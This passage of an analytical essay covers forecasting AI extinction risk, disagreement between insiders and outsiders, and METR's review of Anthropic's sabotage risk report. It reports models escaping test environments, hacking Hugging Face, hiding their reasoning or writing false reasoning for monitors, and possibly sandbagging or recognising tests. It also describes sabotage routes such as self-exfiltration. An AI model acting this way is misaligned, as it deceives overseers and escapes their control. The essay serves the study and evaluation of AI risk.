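To combine the branches, seven superforecasters considered all 16 combinations of yes and no answers to four high-scoring questions. They estimated how likely each combination was and how likely extinction would be if it occurred. On average, their answers implied a 0.94% risk of extinction. The risk would fall to about 0.3% if none of the four events happened and rise to about 10% if all four did.

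FRI also published a simpler tree with two of the events. In one, experts conclude that pathogens able to cause human extinction will be feasible and cheap. In the other, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response does not reduce the danger. The superforecasters put the chance of both events at 2.82%, and the chance of extinction if both happen at 6.21%. The product, 0.18%, is less than a fifth of the total risk, so most of the risk they see is in futures where at least one of the two events does not happen.

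### One branch, and one person

The concerned experts' average estimate of the probability of extinction was 16.8%. They gave administrative disempowerment a 37% chance, and if it happened, their estimate of extinction would rise by a factor of 1.9 on average, to about 32%. A single forecaster with these figures would have to lower the estimate to about 8% if the event did not happen, because 37% × 32% + 63% × 8% is about 17%.

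The superforecasters gave the event a 16% chance, and on average they would multiply their much lower estimates by 13 if it happened. That average comes almost entirely from one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. Multiplying 0.5% by 10% gives 0.05%, so scenarios in which the event happens account for half of this person's 0.1% estimate. Of the other seven, three would not change their estimates and one would lower theirs.

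FRI scored each question by its value of information (VOI) as a share of the maximum, as in the 2023 study. This question scored 25% for the one superforecaster and averaged about 0.5% for the rest. FRI defends using the mean on the grounds that an outlier among eight people may represent a real faction in a larger population. That is possible, but a single answer is weak evidence that the faction exists.

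The superforecasters gave a 33% chance that deep-learning revenue would double every two years until 2030, while the experts gave 17%. If it did, the superforecasters would multiply their risk estimates by 2.5 and the experts would multiply theirs by 1.2. The experts may update less because they already expect powerful AI.

### Tree questions against popular questions

For comparison, FRI took ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold. The table gives mean scores for selected questions as shares of the maximum VOI.

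| Event | Date | Superforecasters | Concerned experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
| Administrative disempowerment | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI that seeks power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Extinction-level pathogens become feasible | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
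| High investment in AI, little attention to safety | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
| No aligned artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| From a site: AI passes a Turing test that is the subject of a famous bet | 2030 | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| From a site: machines match human intelligence | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

Among superforecasters, nine of the 13 tree questions scored higher than every question from the sites. For questions resolving by 2030, the tree questions were on average nine times as informative as those from the sites, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). For questions resolving later, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not significant.

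Without the one extreme answer on administrative disempowerment, the ninefold advantage is still about sixfold. But the comparison somewhat favored the tree questions, because most of them had survived a round of scoring by the same superforecasters, while FRI chose the sites' questions for their popularity, including one about robot football. The two tree questions that FRI kept at random scored 0.02% and 0.26%, no better than the sites' questions. The scoring may therefore explain as much of the advantage as the interviews do, and a forecasting site could probably get part of the benefit by scoring the questions it already has.

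The experts rated only two questions from the sites. The one about the Turing test came last among their questions for 2030, but the one about matching human intelligence came third of the 13 they saw. The case for the method therefore rests almost entirely on eight superforecasters. No difference between two individual questions was statistically significant in either group. All the experts were worried and none of the superforecasters were, so the study cannot separate the effect of worry from that of expertise. McCaslin and colleagues also note that nobody knows how accurate people are at conditional forecasts, and that their participants often gave impossible ones at first.

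FRI has since put the ultimate question and four of the indicators on a public site, where anyone can forecast the risk with and without each event (Metaculus, *Conditional Trees*, 2024). After 2030, FRI could ask the original participants whether their estimates changed as they had predicted.

The results are discouraging for anyone who wants early signs that would change the experts' forecasts. The experts' questions resolving by 2030 averaged 0.63% of the maximum, compared with 5.9% for their 2050 and 2070 questions.

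An experiment can sometimes give an earlier answer. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report on a trial that tested whether AI chatbots helped 153 novices with laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. Forecasters had expected 27% of those with chatbots to complete the three main tasks, but 5.2% did. Their median estimate of the probability that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028 then fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a later trial found a fivefold benefit from AI, the median would rise to 0.7%. The forecasters' estimates also moved closer together, but they had seen one another's forecasts as well as the result, so either could be the reason.

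### What an event causes and what it reveals

If no aligned AGI existed by 2070, the concerned experts would become more worried and the superforecasters slightly less. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the event as a sign that nobody had built AGI at all. The two groups could therefore draw different conclusions from the event even if they agreed about its effects.

Safety regulation has the same problem. In *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, asked Claude Opus 5 how likely AI was to cause more than $1 billion of damage in a single event. Claude answered 62% if the United States legislated a pause in training the most advanced AI before the end of 2026, and 8% if it did not. It gave the pause a 1.5% chance. It reasoned that only a severe shock could make Congress act so quickly and that such a shock would also make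 damage more likely, not that the pause itself would cause disasters.

A law can halve a risk and still appear to raise it. In an invented example, ten of 100 possible futures contain an early shock. The law passes in five of those ten and in five of the other 90.

| | Futures | Risk of disaster with the law | Risk without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shock | 10 | 30% | 60% |
| No shock | 90 | 2% | 4% |

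Half of the futures with the law contain a shock, so the conditional forecast of risk if the law passes is the average of 30% and 2%, or 16%. Only five of the 90 futures without the law contain a shock, and the conditional forecast there is about 7%. To find the law's effect, we have to impose it in all 100 futures, which gives 10% × 30% + 90% × 2% = 4.8%, and then withhold it in all of them, which gives 9.6%. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) writes a conditional forecast as P(Y|X) and a forecast under an imposed condition as P(Y|do(X)).

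Someone looking for a crux needs the conditional forecast, because an observer who learns only that the law has passed should become more worried. A legislator deciding how to vote needs the causal forecast. McCaslin and colleagues did not restrict their trees to causes or ask interviewees which links were causal, so the trees don't show which events to promote or prevent.

The two effects can also cancel out. If only a quarter of the futures with the law contained a shock, both conditional forecasts would be about 9%, even though the law would still halve the risk. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* advises users that a condition does not bear on the outcome if the forecasts with and without it are nearly identical, but in this example it does. The effects may also have cancelled out for required testing, which scored zero in the 2023 study.

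In 2023, the median concerned participant expected to become less worried after two AI disasters of increasing size, since disasters might frighten governments into acting. A question can partly avoid this effect by specifying how people respond. The superforecasters' top tree question requires the response to be ineffective, and a "yes" would multiply their estimates by 23 on average.

FutureSearch's remedy is to have the AI imagine advising someone who will soon make a decision that is hard to reverse. This may suit a grantmaker, but it doesn't suit a legislature, and the company acknowledges that it hasn't fixed the pause example.

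### AI systems as conditional forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several AI systems were about as accurate as superforecasters on ordinary questions. The institute had to extrapolate from superforecaster predictions it last collected in 2024. Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) reports that by November the best specialised systems equalled or beat top humans, with general-purpose models about six months behind.

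About a year earlier, FRI had tested AI systems on conditional questions. The systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, apparently because they did not fully understand the idea of a condition. The FRI researchers Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, but they expected gradual improvement. They also expected a new benchmark to give a better measure within a few months.

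Causal forecasts are hard to score because history happens only once. Lee and colleagues avoid this problem by using Freeciv, a strategy game about rival civilisations. They save a game, change one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government, and continue playing. In a pilot with nine AI models from 2025, every model forecast the altered games better on average when it knew about the change. But Claude Opus 4.5's average squared error rose from about 0.17 on the ordinary version to 0.36 when the researchers told it of a real change of government. Answering 50% every time would have given an error of 0.25.

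AI systems are also not yet good at proposing cruxes. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 293 questions from a prediction market and asked them for events in the following month that would move the price. The best models only narrowly beat a baseline that picked moments at random. More capable models did better, so newer ones may well have improved.

Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models to name in advance the questions on which their own repeated forecasts would differ, in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* The models' answers matched the real differences less often than a random shuffle would have. For example, a model forecasting whether Frontier Airlines would go bankrupt named the company's cash reserves, but its forecasts also differed over how much a rival's recent bankruptcy mattered. Generating many forecasts and comparing them in pairs worked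 better. People may also have trouble predicting their cruxes, since several participants in the 2023 study changed their estimates for reasons they had not expected to matter.

Cheap AI forecasts would make much larger trees possible. FRI's 75 questions form 2,775 pairs, and at 20 minutes a pair one person would need more than 900 hours. Ten yes-or-no events have 1,024 combinations, and Alexander notes that forecasting them all would be an absurd amount of work for a human but only a somewhat larger bill for an AI. No question would have to be dropped after a one-minute guess. Extra branches could also separate causes from signals, as the row for shocks does in the invented example. These branches would have to describe conditions that exist before the law passes, because holding fixed something the law changes, such as how carefully companies test their models, would hide part of the law's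 effect.

More branches could also expose unstated assumptions. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that AI risk figures differ partly because some people expect strict regulation and heavy investment in safety while others do not. Suppose two people both put the risk at 3% if governments respond strongly and 30% if they don't. One gives a strong response a 90% chance and arrives at 5.7%, while the other gives it 20% and arrives at 24.6%. A tree with a branch for government response would show that they disagree only about how likely a strong response is.

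A large tree can be consistent and still wrong. In *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026), Merrill, Lee and Karger found that more capable models made worse forecasts of quantities that grow at an accelerating rate but may suddenly change course, which could describe AI progress. In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. The Navier–Stokes solution came in September and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. For now, opponents would do better to use an AI's tree to find the forks where they differ, and put their own probabilities on those.

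## Insiders' estimates in September 2026 and the question of private evidence

The forecasters in the 2022 tournament and the 2023 study worked mostly from public information. Staff at AI companies also see unreleased models. A staff member's high estimate of the risk might be based on results that would alarm anyone who saw them, or on a belief the person held before taking the job.

### The statements and the reaction

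On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported that he wrote on X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's research on supervising AI systems more capable than people, said that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

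Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compares this with 6.1 million for a nearly identical post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024. Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, since Americans had turned against data centres by the time Coxon posted, and warns that a large audience is not in itself evidence that Coxon's claim is more credible than Geoffrey Hinton's 2023 warning.

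The headline of the Associated Press report, *Gambling with our lives* (Huamani, 2026), refers to what Coxon "saw in 3 years of working at the lab". But the passages Axios quotes describe his colleagues' beliefs, including those of executives who sound calm in the press and frightened in private. Those are private opinions rather than private evidence. Hubinger also said that current risks were low (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*), so his figure depends mainly on what he expects of systems that don't exist yet.

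Critics concentrated on the number. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, writes that Hubinger's 10% sounds "like he knows something we don't" but is only a hunch expressed as a percentage, which people believe because of his job. Shendruk quotes the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that people forecasting extinction from AI have no special knowledge, evidence or models. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that the public takes such figures as expert estimates, although no field has a record of predicting such events and the figures are "built mostly from priors and judgment". Gold favors continuing the warnings without the percentages. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, recalls a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that the company was months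 away from runaway self-improvement.

Axios had already answered a different charge, that Anthropic and OpenAI were hyping their products to raise their valuations and invite favourable regulation. It wrote that its reporters had talked for months with dozens of insiders at the companies, who sounded increasingly frightened, and that it would be reckless to ignore people who see unreleased models. It also conceded that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise". Its other article that day noted that Hinton and Elon Musk had given similar figures for years, and that inside a lab 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. These points undercut Axios's case for heeding insiders, because if 10% mostly expresses uncertainty, and people outside the labs arrive at it too, the figure is little evidence of what Hubinger has seen.

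The critics go too far in places. Shendruk claims that expert guesses are no better than anyone else's, but participants in the 2022 tournament forecast the next few years much more accurately than educated members of the public did. Without a number, Hubinger's warning would be only that AI could kill all humans, and someone who puts the probability at 0.12% could agree with that.

### Why the same prior should lead to agreement

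Aumann (*Agreeing to Disagree*, 1976) proved that if two people have the same prior and their current estimates are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's estimate, each knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. The theorem holds even when their estimates rest on completely different evidence.

A card game with the same structure as one of Aumann's examples shows how two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree. A card is drawn from 1, 2, 3 and 4, all equally likely, and Alice and Bob each estimate the probability that it is a 1 or a 4. Alice learns only whether the card is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). Bob learns only whether it is a 4. The card is in fact a 1, so Alice's estimate is 1/2, and Bob, who has ruled out the 4, estimates 1/3. Each can work out the other's estimate. But Bob can't be sure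 that Alice knows his, because for all he knows the card is a 3, in which case she couldn't tell whether his estimate was 1/3 or 1.

Now they talk:

1. Alice says 1/2. Bob learns nothing, because she would say that whatever the card was.
2. Bob says 1/3, which makes it common knowledge that the card is not a 4.
3. Alice says 1/2 again. If she had seen a high card she would now know it was the 3, and would say 0.
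4. Bob concludes that the card is low and moves to 1/2.

Alice has changed Bob's mind by repeating herself.

The proof is short. Let P be the set of possibilities that the two of them commonly know to contain the truth, which by the end of the conversation is {1, 2}. Alice's information divides P into cells, and she knows which cell she is in. If it is common knowledge that her estimate of claim A is q₁, it must be q₁ in every one of those cells. So within each cell the probability of A is q₁ times the probability of the cell, and adding up the cells gives

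P(A and P) = q₁ × P(P)

The same reasoning with Bob's cells gives P(A and P) = q₂ × P(P), so q₁ = q₂.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that if each person's information can take only finitely many forms, two people with a common prior will always reach agreement by stating their estimates in turn and revising them. They may repeat the same conflicting estimates for any number of rounds before one of them suddenly revises. The estimate they agree on can differ from the one they would reach by sharing their evidence directly. Suppose Alice sees one fair coin toss, Bob sees another, and each estimates the chance that the tosses match. Both say 50%, so neither revises, although their combined evidence would give them the answer. Such cases are mathematically rare, because an exact estimate almost always reveals the evidence behind it.

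Readers can infer far less from "greater than 10%." In another of Aumann's examples, Alice and Bob know nothing about a coin's bias and consider every bias equally likely. Alice would estimate a 2/3 chance of heads on the next toss after seeing either one head or three heads and one tail. Bob, who has seen one tail, estimates 1/3. If Alice's estimate comes from one toss, their combined estimate should be 1/2, and if it comes from four, it should be 4/7. So Bob needs to know how much evidence she has as well as her estimate. Hubinger's figure is consistent both with his critics' assumption that he has almost no evidence and with Axios's assumption that he has a good deal.

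The two people must also trust each other. Readers who thought Hubinger's post was marketing did not believe it gave his real estimate, so they had no reason to move their own estimates towards it.

A long deadlock does not prove that two people have different priors. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) proves that any finite exchange of estimates could be the start of a rational conversation between people with a common prior, provided that nobody claims complete certainty and is then contradicted. In one example, both people say 1/4 twice and then jump to 3/4. An expert can also be rational and never change their estimate while the listener's swings about. The participants in the 2023 discussion could therefore have had a common prior, even though eight weeks of discussion did not close the gap. But the paper's examples need carefully arranged information, and nothing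 suggests that the participants' information was arranged that way.

### Objections to a common prior

Aumann took the assumption of a common prior from John Harsanyi, who argued that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities. Aumann was less sure, observing that people who respect each other's opinions still disagree heartily. That might be evidence against Harsanyi's view, but such people might also suspect each other of bias. The psychologist Amos Tversky suggested to him that people disregard information that is unpleasant or doesn't fit what they already think. So if two people share their evidence and still disagree, the cause may be bias in one or both of them rather than different priors.

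Other economists, including Stephen Morris and Faruk Gul, rejected the argument that rationality requires a common prior. Their objection is strong when applied to superhuman AI, because people can use the laws of probability to revise a prior but not to choose which of the competing reference classes to start from.

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, answers by examining where priors come from. If you learned that you believe fleas sing because an experimenter altered your brain, you would give up the belief. Similarly, if you are more optimistic than your sister because you inherited different genes, that inheritance had nothing to do with whether optimism is justified, so you have no reason to trust your outlook over hers.

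Hanson makes this precise by imagining each person before they have received a prior, with beliefs about how people get their priors. He requires the probability that person gives an event, conditional on who receives which prior, to equal the probability their own prior gives it. Someone who keeps an unusual prior must therefore believe that it came from a process that tracks the truth, and that other people's priors are informative only to the extent that they vary with it. In Hanson's example, two astronomers with the same data disagree about whether the universe is finite. Neither can consistently believe that their priors could just as easily have been swapped. If they agree closely enough about where their priors came from, they must have the same prior.

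The theorem follows from Hanson's condition, but a critic can reject the condition because it requires people to have beliefs from a standpoint that nobody has occupied. Still, it suggests that both sides can fairly be asked whether the causes of their views depend on whether AI is dangerous. If a researcher worries about AI because of friends at university, or a forecaster is calm by temperament, those causes don't.

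Hanson uses "prior" to mean a belief held before any experience, but what forecasters call their priors usually reflect a lifetime of experience. A superforecaster's low starting estimate may draw on hundreds of scored questions in which dramatic change did not happen. That experience is also evidence, though it is hard to pass on, so an insider may lack some of the skeptic's evidence as well.

### What a Bayes factor of 208 would require

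The skeptics' 0.12% corresponds to odds of 0.0012 / 0.9988 = 0.0012014, and the concerned group's 20% corresponds to odds of 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25. Dividing the second by the first gives the factor of 208 between them. The factor needed to reach Hubinger's figure depends on an outsider's initial estimate.

| Starting figure | Target | Bayes factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| Skeptics of 2023, existential catastrophe by 2100: 0.12% | Concerned group: 20% | 208 |
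| Skeptics of 2023, existential catastrophe by 2100: 0.12% | Hubinger's 10% | 92 |
| Superforecasters of 2022, extinction by 2100: 0.38% | Hubinger's 10% | 29 |
| Superforecasters of 2022, extinction by 2050: 0.03% | Hubinger's 10% | 370 |

The last row is the closest match in dates, and it still understates the factor, because Hubinger's decade ends in 2036.

For a factor of 208, evidence that a company was certain to find in a world where AI later destroys us must have less than a 0.5% chance of being found in a world where it doesn't. Few alarming results meet that standard. Suppose a company discovers that its best model hides its reasoning. If that would happen in 90% of the worlds where AI later destroys us and in 30% of the others, where people notice the problem and fix it, the factor is 3. The skeptic's estimate would then rise from 0.12% to 0.36%.

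Insiders have had private evidence about what AI can do. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from an unreleased research version of Claude. Anyone who had watched such a model at work might well have predicted a Millennium Prize solution more accurately than the best forecasters, who gave it a 5% chance that summer.

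Evidence about capability can close only part of the gap. When the tournament superforecasters assumed that general AI would arrive by 2070, their odds of extinction rose by a factor of only about 4.5. If the skeptics of 2023 responded in the same way, a gap of about 46-fold would remain. Closing it would require evidence about what goals such systems would have and whether people could control them.

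A factor of 46 is possible. It could come from a company finding that its models keep trying to disable their overseers under realistic conditions, even after every known remedy, while other companies find the same with different training methods. Six findings with a factor of 2 each would also be enough, since they multiply to 64. But the findings would have to be independent, and six experiments on models from one company share most of their causes.

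The statements themselves are much weaker evidence. Suppose senior staff would make them in 90% of the worlds heading for catastrophe and in 60% of the others, since worried people work at these companies either way. The statements then multiply the skeptic's odds of catastrophe by 1.5, which raises the skeptic's estimate to 0.18%.

### Separating private evidence from priors

The two explanations lead to different expectations.

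| Test | If private evidence explains the gap | If priors explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal findings become public | Outsiders move towards insiders | The gap remains |
| People with equal access give estimates | Their estimates are similar | They differ widely |
| Estimates from before and after access | They rise with access | High estimates came first |
| Each side predicts the other's update | Insiders expect informed outsiders to join them | Insiders expect them to stay where they are |

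Companies and governments made a good deal of internal evidence public in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that during a test, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and that researchers later found the agents had built their own message board. Anthropic and Meta had seen models escape from test environments. The UK AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models. In August Anthropic described an unreleased "Model 2", which was noticeably better at many internal tasks, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

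Outsiders responded in different ways. The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to worry more about climate change, but in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) takes the danger from AI more seriously after learning disturbing details of the Hugging Face incident and reading Soares and Yudkowsky's book. He says he is still too uncertain to defend any particular position. Robins concluded from that year's incidents that people were more likely to stop a dangerous AI in time. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that AI forecasting systems in a project involving Philip Tetlock still gave AI less than a 5% chance of killing about a billion people by 2050. The disclosures therefore did not bring outsiders to Hubinger's figure, which counts against the idea that the gap was mostly due to evidence of the kind disclosed that summer, though the companies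 may have held back stronger material.

Mills's report, from 24 November, is the fullest public account of what staff think of the unreleased models. More than two dozen sources described debates at Anthropic and OpenAI over models that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release. They said the models had been hard or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false version of it for human monitors. Such evidence about control could change a skeptic's estimate. But the public has only descriptions from people who chose to speak to a reporter, and doesn't know how often the behavior occurred or under what test conditions. A model can also be too dangerous to release because it would help hackers, which is a much smaller harm than human extinction.

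Some insiders consider the problem fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company might slow down or hold models back, and OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model, while Anthropic said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. That comparison is weaker evidence because each company was judging its own models.

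The evidence from seniority is also mixed. Marks said that senior staff are more concerned, which we would expect if they see more private evidence. Yet several of Mills's sources thought executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, even though executives can see almost anything they ask for. Marks may have meant senior researchers, or the executives may be as frightened in private as Coxon claims.

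Two interviews by AI Impacts, a research group, include numerical estimates. In *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims*, an anonymous member of a major lab's alignment team put extinction by 2100 at 25% and permanent disempowerment at 85%. In *Interview with Jacob Hilton on the strength of the evidence*, Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, put extinction at 1–10%. Their odds of extinction differ by a factor of 3 to 33. Hilton's employer does not develop frontier models, so the two may not have had equal access to private evidence, but both know the subject well.

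High estimates long predate the models of 2026. Soares, who did not work for an AI developer, gave Carlsmith's scenario more than 77% when he reviewed the 2021 report. The concerned group of 2023 started at 25%. Hinton left Google that year and put catastrophe at 10–20%. He recently told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable", though nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. None of these people needed to see a 2026 model to reach Hubinger's range. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, wrote in the week he joined its board that building superintelligence without better alignment would probably mean losing control of it permanently. He had joined so recently that he is very unlikely to have based this view on board papers.

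Such comparisons show that a high figure doesn't require private evidence, but they don't show whether private evidence raised Hubinger's. We would need his estimates over time to tell. If an insider said, "I was at 2% a year ago and I am at 10% now because of results I cannot publish", an outsider could calculate that the results had a Bayes factor of about 5.4. A skeptic at 0.12% who fully trusted that judgment would move to 0.65%. The change in the insider's figure is more useful than the figure itself because it separates the new evidence from the prior without revealing the results, though it still depends on the insider having interpreted them correctly.

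**Predicting the update.** Hanson describes the idea behind this test in a later essay, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*. Suppose Alice estimates a quantity, predicts Bob's later estimate, and tells him whether she expects it to be above or below her own. If they are rational and share a prior, she cannot expect his estimate to remain too low after she tells him, because he will take her prediction into account. People often do expect others to remain wrong in this way, which Hanson calls foreseeing to disagree.

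To apply the test, an insider would write down the estimate they expect a particular skeptic to give after seeing the internal results, and the skeptic would do the same for the insider. If Hubinger expected a skeptic at 0.12% to move to 10%, he would be attributing the gap to evidence. An expected move to only 0.5% would mean he attributed most of the gap to something else. Showing the skeptic the results would then test his prediction. Nobody has published such predictions for the September statements. In the 2022 tournament, the people most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts, so insiders may also overestimate how persuasive their evidence is.

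Full disclosure may not produce agreement if the two sides interpret the evidence differently, as the forecasters Kim and Ume did in 2023 when they considered an AI that can copy itself and resist shutdown. Each could correctly predict the other's reaction to such a finding and still disagree about what it meant.

### How selection can look like private evidence

People who already fear AI have a reason to work on making it safe. Imagine 1,000 qualified researchers who have all seen the same public evidence. A hundred of them put the probability of extinction at 20%, and the other 900 put it at 1%. A lab recruits half of the worried researchers and 5% of the others, so it has 50 worried employees and 45 unworried ones. The median estimate is now 20% inside the lab and 1% outside, although nobody in the lab has seen any private evidence.

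Selection can also reproduce the pattern Marks described. If 80% of the worried employees stay for five years but only 40% of the others do, 40 worried and 18 unworried people remain. The average estimate rises from 11% among new recruits to about 14% among senior staff, although again nobody has changed their mind. The effect could be especially strong at Anthropic, which has long presented itself as the lab most concerned with safety (Fortune, 2026). Hubinger, Marks and Benton all work on safety there. Coxon is a partial exception because he researched pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from large amounts of data.

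Selection could also make figures from current staff too low. Leike and Coxon left because they were worried, and others who are equally worried may refuse to join.

Colleagues also influence one another. Lichtenberg describes information cascades, in which people sensibly stop relying on their own judgment once enough others have endorsed a belief. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, but the number of people who agree is then a poor measure of the evidence. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Many of them had read the same reports and talked to the same colleagues, so their signatures don't represent 1,100 independent judgments.

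A better comparison would use people who gain access for reasons unrelated to how worried they are. A company could show its internal results to randomly chosen forecasters, record their estimates before and after, and compare them with the estimates of forecasters who saw only the public material. Government testers and outside reviewers given internal material come closer to this than employees do, but people who apply for such work may also be more worried than average.

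## A developer's risk report and its outside reviewer

An outside reviewer can see some of a company's private evidence without working there. METR, the AI testing nonprofit, has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic assesses the risk from its own models. The reviews show where METR disagreed with the company, but not by how much.

### What Anthropic claimed in 2025

Anthropic (2025) concluded that Claude Opus 4 posed a "very low, but not completely negligible" sabotage risk. This is the risk that a model acts on its own, against its developer's intentions, in a way that contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. Harm that people cause on purpose with a model's help does not count. Anthropic gave no probability, because its staff did not think they understood the routes to catastrophe well enough to agree on one. The conclusion rested on three claims:

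1. Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

Anthropic then examined nine pathways to catastrophe, such as a model deliberately doing poor safety research or copying itself to an outside server. For each, it rated the model's apparent lack of motive, the company's monitoring and other safeguards as weak, moderate or strong reasons for reassurance.

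The pathway it found hardest to rule out was a model leaking company secrets, because a leak takes only one simple act. Leaks count as a catastrophic risk only if Anthropic's success makes an AI catastrophe less likely, an assumption the company states openly. Someone who believes the opposite could accept every fact about leaks and still object to counting them. Anthropic's 2026 list of pathways omits leaks.

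Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* a "risk report" because they were describing the existing risk, not arguing that it met a fixed standard. They also published an internal review by Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, which endorsed the stated level of risk. That endorsement is compatible with Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% eleven months later, because the later estimate was mainly about future models.

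### What METR saw

Anthropic chose its own reviewer, METR, some of whose staff had already commented informally on drafts. METR has its own donors, and its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) does not mention a fee. Over about ten weeks, METR read the full report, a draft of the internal review and samples from Anthropic's tests of Opus 4's behaviour. It also saw the internal evidence behind Anthropic's decision that the model fell below a threshold for dangerous autonomy.

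METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that its conclusions would depend on. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on the reasoning the model writes out before it acts. Such pressure matters because a model penalised in training for writing down bad intentions may learn to keep the intentions but stop writing them down. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found new evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised the report.

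Other answers were harder to check. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, but had completed only one interview by the time it published. It also could not verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power, adjusted for better methods, went into Opus 4 than into earlier models. METR conceded that its methods would not have held up against a developer trying to game the review.

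The public version of the report left out details of how Anthropic trains its models and filters their training data. METR considered these redactions reasonable. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could read the review before publication, and it made no changes.

### The twelve objections

METR's drafts had listed 23 issues. Anthropic dealt with many of them, and the final review has twelve.

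| METR's objection | Severity | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic does not show which evidence its conclusions depend on most | Minor | Weak step |
| A model that is easy to trick is not necessarily bad at complex tasks | Minor | Weak step |
| Opus 4 might manage hour-long software tasks with expensive extra support, for which Anthropic gives no results | Minor | Missing evidence |
| Anthropic gives no details of the training that supposedly makes deliberate underperformance difficult | Minor | Missing evidence |
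| A misaligned model could benefit from hiding its abilities | Minor | Weak step |
| Anthropic does not specify how complex a "complex" task is | Minor | Different definition |
| A model could conceal bad goals without writing any reasoning about them | Significant | Weak step |
| Auditors caught models that researchers had made misaligned on purpose, but those were easy cases | Minor | Weak step |
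| The evidence that training did not teach the model to hide its cheating is unconvincing | Minor | Weak step |
| The model may behave well in tests because it recognises them as tests | Significant | Weak step |
| Anthropic does not explain how it judged the difficulty of sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data | Significant | Missing evidence |
| A model could steer researchers towards the wrong questions as well as spoil their experiments | Minor | Different definition |

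None of these objections changed the conclusion or amounted to distrust of the whole argument. METR agreed with the first claim and "mostly" agreed with the other two. Its main worry was that Opus 4 could be reasoning about bad goals by something like instinct, leaving no trace in its written reasoning. This worry slightly reduced METR's confidence, but METR still thought the risk was low because Opus 4 had limited abilities and earlier models had given little cause for alarm.

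METR's agreement therefore depended heavily on the model being weak. The same objections would matter more for a model that could work reliably for days. METR recommended that Anthropic find ways to measure the limits of models that can do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours.

### The August 2026 report

By August 2026 Anthropic could no longer rely on its models being unreliable after tens of minutes. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first claim about misalignment is instead that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. The report covers Claude Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2. It divides misalignment that arises without anyone intending it into three kinds:

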